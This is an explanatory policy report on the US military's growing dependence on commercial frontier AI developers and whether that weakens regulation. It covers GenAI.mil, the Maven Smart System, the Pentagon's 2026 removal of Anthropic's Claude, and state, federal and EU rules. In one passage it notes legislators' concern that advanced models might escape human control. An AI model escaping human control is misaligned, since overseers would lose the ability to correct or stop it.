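# Military dependence on commercial AI and its effect on the regulation of frontier AI developers

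## Frontier AI developers, their military customers and their regulators

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable available at a given time. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These frontier developers earn most of their money from civilian customers, such as programmers, office workers and businesses that build the models into their own products. Armed forces also use these models. In December 2025 the US Defense Department (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

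Governments have begun to regulate the developers. California's legislature passed a frontier AI law in 2025, citing the danger that advanced models might help people hack computers or carry out biological attacks, or might escape human control.

A national government is therefore both a customer and a regulator of these companies, and the first role might weaken the second. A government that relies on a handful of companies for its defence might exempt them from rules, fail to enforce existing ones, or hesitate to impose new ones. California and New York also regulate developers but do not run the country's defence, so military dependence could affect their rules mainly through federal action, such as a law that overrides them.

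### How one model reaches both civilians and soldiers

*California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's database copy of the state law, defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, produces general outputs and can adapt to many different tasks. Such a model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer.

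Because frontier models are general-purpose, the same model can serve a law firm and an intelligence agency. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), imagines a linguist at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. Such a linguist would be rare, so the agency would have to reserve their time for its most important targets. A model that handles every dialect at once removes that limit. Nobody needs to train it for espionage, because the same training enables it to translate sales contracts and intercepted calls.

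Cost also pushes military and civilian users towards the same product. Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), only five to ten US firms make them. A developer can spread the cost of general training over all its customers, even if it adapts the model for some of them, as xAI did with a government version of Grok.

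Several other organisations usually stand between the developer and a military user. The developer trains the model and controls its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft, runs the model on its computers. For secret work, those computers are on networks separate from the public internet. An integrator, a contractor such as Palantir, connects the model to the customer's data and builds it into a larger system for tasks such as sorting intelligence reports or planning supplies. Officials must also approve the software for use on a network of a given secrecy level, a step called accreditation. The Pentagon grades cloud services by "impact level", and level 6 covers information classified up to Secret.

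Anthropic took this route with its model Claude in November 2024, when it, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's platform, hosted on Amazon's servers at level 6. An analyst using such a system may never open a chatbot, because the model's output can appear as a summary or a ranked list inside a program that carries the integrator's name. Court filings in June 2026 revealed that the government version of Grok had run inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-built system for military intelligence and targeting, during US operations against Iran. GenAI.mil instead gives staff direct access to the chat assistants.

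### What regulating a developer covers

A legislature can regulate a model, the uses of a model or the company that makes it. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour regulating the company. They object that a computing threshold is a poor proxy for what a model can do. They cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold in a bill that California's governor vetoed that month. SB 53 combines the model and company approaches by keeping a computing threshold but reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

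A government can exempt the armed forces from a rule about how AI is used and still regulate everything else the developer sells. It is harder to exempt military work from a rule about how a company trains its models or guards their weights, because the military and civilian versions come from the same training run.

The main US example of testing or licensing AI models before release is voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyber operations. The order states that its provisions on the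 framework do not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

It is debatable how voluntary this is in practice. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) quotes Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji, who describes "soft compliance" in which a company cannot refuse once the White House sees a security risk in its model. Two events in June 2026 support her description. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forced the company to withdraw two of its strongest models, and OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners whom officials approved one by one. The August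 framework, however, does not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that others can run and modify the models.

A stronger power was under negotiation in the Senate that autumn. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of a draft that would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The draft would also require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would override state AI laws. In mid-September the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

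Most of the binding law concerns **reporting and transparency**. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later, according to the National Law Review. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers do not need approval to release a model. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful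 activity of the federal government. This exclusion is one of several national security exemptions in AI law.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The public will not see those reports, because the act exempts them from the state's public records law. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for large developers to register. In November 2026 the state attorney general set up a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

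Illinois has enacted a similar law that takes effect in 2027. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey defends their shared emphasis on disclosure, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission gained on 2 August 2026 the power to fine developers for breaching these duties. The act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

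No equivalent federal law is in force. The leading House proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which six representatives from both parties introduced on 23 July 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as a national framework for developing and deploying frontier models. According to a summary from Representative Lori Trahan (2026), the other lead sponsor, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive incident reports and license the outside organisations that check developers' work. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one that would impose reporting and outside-audit duties on advanced developers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

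**Competition and consumer law** applies to AI developers as it does to other companies. The US Federal Trade Commission enforces federal bans on deceptive practices and unfair methods of competition. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Google's parent company Alphabet, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The orders began a study and contained no accusations of lawbreaking.

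**Limits on the pace of development.** A government could cap the computing power a developer uses in training, or require a wait between model generations. Neither the United States nor the EU has such a limit in force. The 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 can delay a release but does not slow training. Calls for limits come from campaigners and researchers. An October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

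The developers that supply the military disagree about how much regulation they want, and not all of them are asking for weak regulation. 高 reports that Anthropic supports mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, while OpenAI wants a single federal standard to replace state laws. Google prefers voluntary audits by an independent body under federal supervision.

### Public regulation and a buyer's conditions

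The instruments above are all forms of public regulation, meant to protect people from harm that a developer or its models might cause, including people who never bought anything from the developer. A military buyer also sets rules for its suppliers, but it does so to get a product that works, stays available, keeps information secret and does what commanders need. The buyer writes these requirements into a contract that binds only the parties, and its usual sanction is to stop buying.

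In a 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier from covered government systems on security grounds. A federal judge blocked that step in March 2026. The government was treating Anthropic harshly while asking it to remove restrictions, and an "any lawful use" term leaves the public with only the protection that existing law provides. A government can therefore be a demanding customer and a lenient regulator of the same company, so its demands as a customer do not show that it regulates the company strictly.

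The roles of customer and regulator can overlap. Governments sometimes set rules for AI through individual purchase agreements instead of statutes, a practice called regulation by contract. If an agency refuses to buy any model that has not passed a safety test, civilians who use the same model may benefit too. But this protection lasts only as long as the agency requires the test, and a developer can avoid the test by giving up the sale.

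Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA decides which models the framework covers. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a branch of the military customer also helps to run the government's main testing programme. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models. There is good reason to involve the NSA, because few civilian regulators can match its technical skill. But the test concerns cyber capabilities, and the order does not direct the agency to look for the other harms that SB 53 covers. Companies also have sales in mind when they discuss safety with the White House. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes them as pitching ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing".

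### The argument from dependence and two replies

According to the argument that military dependence weakens regulation, armed forces are coming to rely on frontier models that only a few companies can supply and that they cannot quickly replace. A rule that delays, restricts or weakens one of those companies would therefore harm the government's own defence, so the government will exempt its suppliers from such rules, enforce them leniently, or hesitate to make them.

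A military can rely on frontier AI developers in two ways. Under single-supplier dependence, it needs one particular company. It can end this dependence by adding a second supplier, provided it can bear the switching cost, which is the time, money and lost performance involved in replacing one model with another. Under industry-wide dependence, it needs frontier developers as a group. Buying from Google as well as OpenAI does not reduce this second kind of dependence, because a strict law on frontier developers would apply to both.

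One counterargument is that the military's dependence on AI developers brings them more government control, because a state that cannot do without a company has a strong reason to control it. The United States already has legal means to do so, such as the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production, and demand information, for national defence.

The other reply is that the dependence is too slight to affect regulation. Several developers compete for military business, most of their revenue comes from elsewhere, and armed forces could cope with losing a model, either by replacing it or by doing without. If so, regulating a developer would do little to weaken a country's defence, and weak rules must have another explanation, such as lobbying or fear of falling behind China.

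## How militaries came to rely on commercial models, and what replacing one takes

### Why the Pentagon buys frontier models

Governments paid to develop much of the military technology of the twentieth century, and civilian uses often came later. AI has mostly developed in the opposite order. In the doctoral thesis *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) describes AI as a technology that companies fund and advance mainly for civilian purposes, and adds that the Pentagon lags far behind them in using it.

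The most obvious reason the Pentagon does not train its own frontier model is cost. In June 2025 it signed an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, and in July it signed agreements of the same size with Anthropic, Google and xAI. Together they are worth up to $800 million, which might not pay for even one model, since the most expensive cost billions. The Pentagon can use all four companies' models for that sum because civilian buyers cover most of the development costs.

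Training also takes vast numbers of specialised chips, and each developer has tied itself to particular suppliers. According to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, Anthropic trains its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google uses its own chips, and xAI relies mostly on Nvidia's H100s. Developers have long-term contracts for this hardware, and one that switched to another company's machines would lose months of work. The Pentagon also rents cloud computing, and Amazon is the largest provider under its main contract. If the Pentagon trained a model on rented machines, it would depend less on the developers but more on the cloud companies, including Google, which is also a developer.

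A government finds it harder to hire AI specialists than a company that can offer shares and Silicon Valley salaries does. Bowne accepts that the Pentagon should train more specialists of its own, but argues that it cannot adopt AI at the speed and scale it wants without commercial firms. Speed matters because the best model changes often. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that the leader changes every month, "maybe every week" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Traditional defence contracts fix the requirements at the start, so a frontier model that the Pentagon ordered this way and received several years later would be out of date.

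These obstacles are much smaller for narrower kinds of AI. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, has handled production of computer-vision models. A model that only recognises vehicles in satellite images costs far less to train than one that can write code and summarise reports in dozens of languages. Militaries therefore depend on frontier developers for general-purpose models, not for all military AI.

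### From Project Maven to GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017, according to the technology outlet Pirate Wires. The project's first task was to find people and vehicles in drone footage, and Google was one of the contractors. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the work, and in 2018 the company announced that it would not renew the contract. Google's civilian business was large enough that it could give up the contract over its staff's objections to the work.

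Other contractors continued the work, and Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which does much more than search drone footage. CSIS lists target management, operational planning and object detection among the system's functions. The system also offers generative AI, which is the function a frontier model such as Claude serves.

Claude reached the armed forces in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, sets out the history as undisputed fact. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the government approved Claude for impact levels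 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified information.

Anthropic's lead on classified networks owed much to its business partners. A defence official told Defense One that Claude was the easiest frontier model to deploy on Amazon's cloud, where the Pentagon already did much of its computing. Palantir, whose software the armed forces already used, became the main channel for Claude, according to Fortune (2026). In a podcast interview summarised in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Michael also credited Anthropic's decision to send engineers to work alongside its customers, and said its rivals had pursued large organisations less aggressively. The Pentagon had signed agreements of the same size with all four companies, but by the start of 2026 Claude was the only frontier model running on the classified networks.

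For everyday office work, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, planning to reach more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The dispute with Anthropic kept Claude off the platform, and ChatGPT and Grok arrived only on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok all have approval for level 5, so staff can use them for sensitive planning and logistics documents but not for secret ones.

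The Maven Smart System grew quickly in 2026. In March, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg placed it under the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to CSIS. Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026), citing Reuters, says the Pentagon also made it a "program of record", a status that makes it easier for the whole military to adopt. By September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, the Pentagon's AI chief said in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. As the Pentagon retires older systems, it has fewer to fall back on.

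### How much the developers need defence money

Anthropic's two-year agreement of July 2025 is worth at most $100 million a year on average. It could have supplied about 2% of the company's annualised revenue in August 2025, which Anthropic reported as more than $5 billion. By February 2026 annual revenue had reached $14 billion, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, and the share had fallen below 1%. Sales at the largest developers have kept growing since then.

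These percentages exclude any defence money that reaches a developer through Palantir or a cloud company, and the Pentagon may have spent less than the $200 million ceiling. Companies may also value military work for reasons besides revenue. Bowne surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms, who on the whole found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its procurement rules. But even if defence sales were several times larger than the agreement, Anthropic would still earn most of its money elsewhere.

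An integrator such as Palantir has much more to lose than a model developer if it displeases the military. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies have a potential value of more than $1 billion, according to a Reuters report of 19 March 2026.

The Pentagon had little power over Anthropic as a paying customer. It could do more damage by telling its contractors to stop using Claude, because Anthropic had said that eight of the ten largest US firms were its customers. Unlike most traditional arms manufacturers, a frontier developer can turn down its main government buyer and carry on much as before. That gives the developer some bargaining power if the buyer would find it hard to switch to another supplier.

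### What makes a model hard to replace

Installing a different model takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, in which a source close to Palantir says, "It's simple to swap out the models." The harder part of switching is dealing with everything around the model.

Accreditation accounts for some of the time it takes to replace a model. Cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests on each new model before officials approve it for operational use. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". A developer without a facility clearance may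 have to wait longer, as Anthropic did.

Engineers then have to rebuild the connections between the model and the customer's data. According to Defense One's sources, they must also reconfigure the data that goes into the model and reconsider how the military shares information with intelligence agencies that also use Claude. Prompts need revising too, because one that works well with one model may work poorly with another. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters on 4 March 2026 that the Maven Smart System contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Pentagon developers also stood to lose the small automated assistants, called agents, that they had built to search large collections of data.

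Evaluators also have to test how well the new model performs its tasks, separately from whether it is secure. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Some of this testing expense would arise even without a change of supplier, because Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which the Pentagon then has to test from the beginning. A customer that wants to stay at the frontier pays for retesting several times a year, whichever company it buys from.

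Staff need time to adjust as well. People who have used Claude for months know which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worries that they will keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones, and that they may trust the new model too much in the meantime. The most experienced users have the most to relearn because they built the most elaborate workflows.

Finally, the replacement may be worse. One contractor told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another official said that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. The loss in performance may last only months if rival models improve that quickly.

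Much of this expense does not recur. Once OpenAI's models are approved to run on a secret network and Palantir has written prompts for them, the Pentagon can return to them more cheaply later. Moving from one supplier to three is therefore likely to cost more than any later switch among the three.

### The removal of Claude, February to October 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace Anthropic's products under a deadline, after a dispute with the company. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer sent a memo telling every part of the department to remove them within 180 days, which would end on 1 September if counted from the date of the memo. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), relaying a report from the trade publication Breaking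 Defense, says the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to finish by 1 September, earlier than the Pentagon's own deadline. The department's deadline may therefore have been somewhat later than the memo implies.

Forecasts of how long replacement would take varied widely. In late February, people familiar with the dispute told Defense One that the military might go three months or longer without such a powerful tool on its classified networks, and that replacing the capability could take a year or more. Saunders estimated that certification would take 12 to 18 months. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said only that it would take more than a month to begin moving away from the products the military was then using against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

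Reuters found that some staff were "slow-rolling" the switch from Claude because they were still building workflows with it. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle. Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

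The Pentagon did not quite finish within 180 days of the memo. On 10 September, nine days after that period ended, Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (carried in Spanish by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). A Korean account of that report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. It gives the planned date as the end of August and the delay as about two months, although the BBC reported the change only five weeks after that date. A week after the BBC's report, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations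 (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

The BBC's report came 214 days, or seven months, after the order of 5 March. That is more than double the shortest forecast and little more than half of 12 months, the low end of the range for certification. The comparison is rough because the forecasts and the outcome measure different things. Defense One's sources were estimating when the military would again have a tool as good as Claude, whereas Michael was counting how much work had moved to other models, which may do it less well. Michael also did not explain what the 90% was a share of. Both men had reasons to describe the change as painless, because the Pentagon was in court against Anthropic and Palantir was selling the system that had lost Claude.

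Several things may explain why the change took less time than Saunders expected. Palantir's platform already had approval, so a new model could go into an existing system, and senior officials wanted quick results. They may also have accepted less testing than usual. If so, the Pentagon saved time by taking on risk, which the seven-month figure doesn't measure. The harm would show up later as errors in intelligence reports or plans, which outsiders would probably never hear about.

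It is also unclear when the Maven Smart System, the most important of the systems involved, stopped using Claude. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said on 12 March that the company's products were still integrated with Anthropic's models, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). On 20 March, Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps told Janes that the Corps would not be using Claude in Maven. But Stanley had just said that the transition for operations in Iran would not start for more than a month. In September Michael said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", but the October news reports still presented Maven as the main example of a system that had to change.

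Most of these statements can be true together. Different services use Maven, and a service that had not yet built much on Claude could give it up at once. Maven can also run more than one model, as it did when the government version of Grok ran inside it during the Iran campaign. If both Stanley and Michael were right, the main change happened between the second half of April and about July. The Pentagon's most important AI system would then have changed over in two to five months, and less prominent systems would have caused the delay into September.

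### How badly the Pentagon needed Claude

Officials who wanted to stop using Claude provided some of the best evidence that the Pentagon depended on it, because their remarks weakened the government's own bargaining position. In February 2026 a senior administration official conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. An official quoted in another Axios report expected that disentangling the Pentagon from Claude would be enormously painful.

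Michael said he noticed the dependence in January, after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic had asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael wondered what would happen if the model refused a request during the next operation. He took the matter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and the leadership realised, in Michael's words, that "we're potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

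The military also kept using Claude in the war against Iran after the president ordered agencies to stop, according to CBS News reporting relayed in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026). The phase-out period allowed this, but the continued use suggests that commanders preferred not to change models in the middle of a campaign.

Claude's contribution to that campaign is harder to measure. The US military used the Maven Smart System to strike as many as 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post article that the Italian outlet Startmag summarised. But Maven also draws on computer vision and other software, so the language model's role can't be determined from the number of targets. Kahn describes Claude in the Pentagon as more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It summarised information and had no connection to anything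 that could fire a weapon.

Accounts of the Maduro raid conflict in the same way. Axios reported that the military used Claude in the operation, and took this as a sign of how embedded the model was. In Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, a journalist who had talked with people at Palantir concluded that Claude "played no meaningful role", because the technology was not yet good enough. Both accounts may be right, since a model can summarise documents for an operation that would have gone ahead without it. The Pentagon itself did not know clearly how much its commands used Anthropic's products, and at the end of February it was asking them.

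Users seem to have accepted the substitutes. Michael said that people who worked with Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. This is weak evidence about quality, because he gave no test results and had led the negotiations with Anthropic. The claim is still plausible, because the Pentagon was comparing new models from OpenAI with the versions of Claude it had installed before the dispute. In Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China*, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had predicted some disruption but thought that military use of the technology was too new for the loss of one model to matter much.

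One official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes at home, with a paid Claude account, what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to restrictions on GenAI.mil, where staff could not build agents or connect a model to their email. Those restrictions would have slowed Claude too, so the comparison does not prove that the Pentagon had lost something valuable. For office work of this kind, the Pentagon's own rules may limit performance more than its choice of supplier does.

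The NSA's use of Mythos Preview is stronger evidence of need. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and limited it to about 40 organisations because it could attack computer systems. Two sources told Axios that the NSA was using it, and one said that use was spreading in the wider department (*Scoop*, 2026). At the time, the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security. The district court noted that the government had also discussed collaborating with Anthropic on Mythos, and that the White House budget office was reportedly preparing procedures for other agencies to use it.

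Axios could not establish what the NSA did with Mythos, though other organisations mostly used it to search their own systems for weaknesses. Several companies could supply a model that summarised intelligence reports, but in April few if any could match Mythos at finding flaws in software. The NSA had to defend government networks and could not wait for another developer to catch up, because its adversaries might obtain a similar tool first. So a military can have good substitutes for most of what a developer sells and still badly need one product. The NSA also has a role in the White House testing framework, so it may have to assess products that it relies on.

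### Single-supplier and industry-wide dependence

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is good evidence that a determined government can end its dependence on a single developer. It took about seven months, during a war, and Claude was more deeply embedded than any other model. The legal dispute did not stop the work, even though a district court ruled against the Pentagon in August. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation in a separate case, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

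The circumstances were favourable, however. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and xAI and Google were willing to follow. The Pentagon also kept Claude running while it prepared the replacements, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered to help with the handover. A sudden loss would have been much worse, but it is less likely than Michael feared, because Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon or its contractor has installed it. A developer that falls out with the military can withhold its next model and its engineers' help, but the old model keeps working and only gradually becomes outdated.

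Michael now says it was a mistake to rely on a single model, whichever company made it. He wants several suppliers on identical terms, and the Pentagon can resist pressure from any one of them more easily than it could in January 2026. But it has become less able to resist pressure from Palantir, whose platform lets it switch between models. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Karp told Fortune, referring to large language models. That platform is difficult to replace, especially after it has absorbed several older systems.

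The episode is much less informative about dependence on frontier developers as a group. Each replacement for Claude came from another frontier developer, so the Pentagon ended the year with more of these suppliers and still needed them as much as before. Measuring industry-wide dependence would require observing an armed force that gave up frontier models altogether, or replaced them with an open-weight model it ran itself. The closest thing to such a test came in March, when some staff briefly returned to Excel and did by hand what Claude had done for them. They managed, but this account comes from one official and covers only a few tasks over a few weeks.

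Military dependence on the AI industry as a whole is probably growing. GenAI.mil gives more than 3 million people a reason to build frontier models into their daily work, and Maven is replacing the armed forces' earlier systems. One official told Vincent that subordinates are no longer allowed to bring in work they have not run through AI at least once. Staff who learn the job this way will find it harder to work without a model than those who went back to Excel in March, and adding a fourth or fifth supplier would not change that.

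## The argument from dependence to weaker regulation, step by step

The claim that military dependence weakens regulation rests on five premises:

1. Armed forces need frontier models for their defence work.
2. Only commercial developers can supply those models.
3. Armed forces cannot quickly replace a supplier they have lost.
4. A proposed rule would interrupt the supply or make it worse.
5. The people who decide on the rule give weight to that loss.

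If all five premises are true, officials have a reason to drop the rule, soften it or exempt military suppliers from it. They may still adopt it if they think it does enough good. If one premise is false, dependence gives them little reason to drop or weaken the rule. Whether the premises are true also varies from rule to rule, so the argument could be right about a pause in training and wrong about incident reports.

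### Need, supply and replacement

The military need for frontier models was still a forecast in August 2024. Masao Dahlgren, a fellow at CSIS, wrote in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) that commercial developers would become a critical part of the defence industry if the Pentagon adopted generative AI widely. At the time, hallucinations were still a major barrier to military use. Two years later, the need is strong for finding software flaws but weaker for summaries and routine paperwork.

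Some military uses may also be unwise. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that general-purpose models should meet the same safety standards as other critical defence systems, and that AI companies have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones to speed up military adoption. If that is right, a rule that kept an unreliable model out of a targeting system would benefit the armed forces.

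The second premise is largely true today. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that studies defence policy, expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies and the government is trying to catch up. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, recommended in October 2024 that governments build military AI separately from commercial systems, partly because an adversary could extract personal data from commercial models and use it as a weapon. A government with its own models could regulate civilian developers strictly without weakening its forces. But it would have to pay for training that civilian customers now finance, and it would probably get worse models.

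Open-weight models are a cheaper alternative, because a military can run them on its own computers without the developer's continuing help. Dahlgren compared scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. In July 2024 the best open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1, scored 87.3, and the leading closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both scored 88.7. He warned that developers had reported these scores themselves and that the test measures performance incompletely. Rich companies had also trained many of the best open-weight models. A military that downloads one can keep it indefinitely, but it still depends on a company to produce the next model.

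The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude, even with several other frontier developers ready to take over. Nobody has measured how long an armed force would need to replace all frontier developers at once.

### Which rules could interrupt supply

A pause on training new models would clearly affect supply. Armed forces could keep using the models they already have, so the loss would be small at first and grow as those models fell behind what was technically possible. The loss would also depend on whether other countries paused. If China observed the same pause, US forces would lose future improvements but would not fall behind a rival.

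A licensing law could interrupt the military's supply of models at two points, before training and before release. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out such a scheme, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. A developer that planned to train a model above a computing threshold would have to ask the regulator for permission, describing the model, the expected growth in its capabilities and the security measures around it. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements for release and an experiment to test each one. The model could be released only after it had passed every test. The military would lose a future model if the regulator refused permission to train, and a finished one if it refused permission to release.

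Even an approval takes time. *Certified Safe* also discusses the US Food and Drug Administration, which had 60 days to reject a new drug under a 1938 law and 180 days after Congress amended it in 1962. If an AI regulator took 180 days to review each model and the armed forces had to wait for its decision, they would always be using models at least six months old.

A law could, however, let the military use a finished model while civilian customers waited for approval. Such an exemption would leave the rest of a release rule intact. The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 already gives the government access to some models before the developer's other partners, so officials can get a model sooner because of testing. Exempting the military from a rule on training is harder, because the military and civilian versions of a model come from the same training run. Dependence is therefore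 a bigger threat to rules on training than to rules on release.

Reporting duties hardly affect supply. California and New York require incident reports but not approval before release, and New York's largest fine is about 0.02% of Anthropic's annual revenue as of February 2026. A report could lead a regulator to demand a change to a model, but any interruption would come from that demand, which the regulator would need a separate legal power to make.

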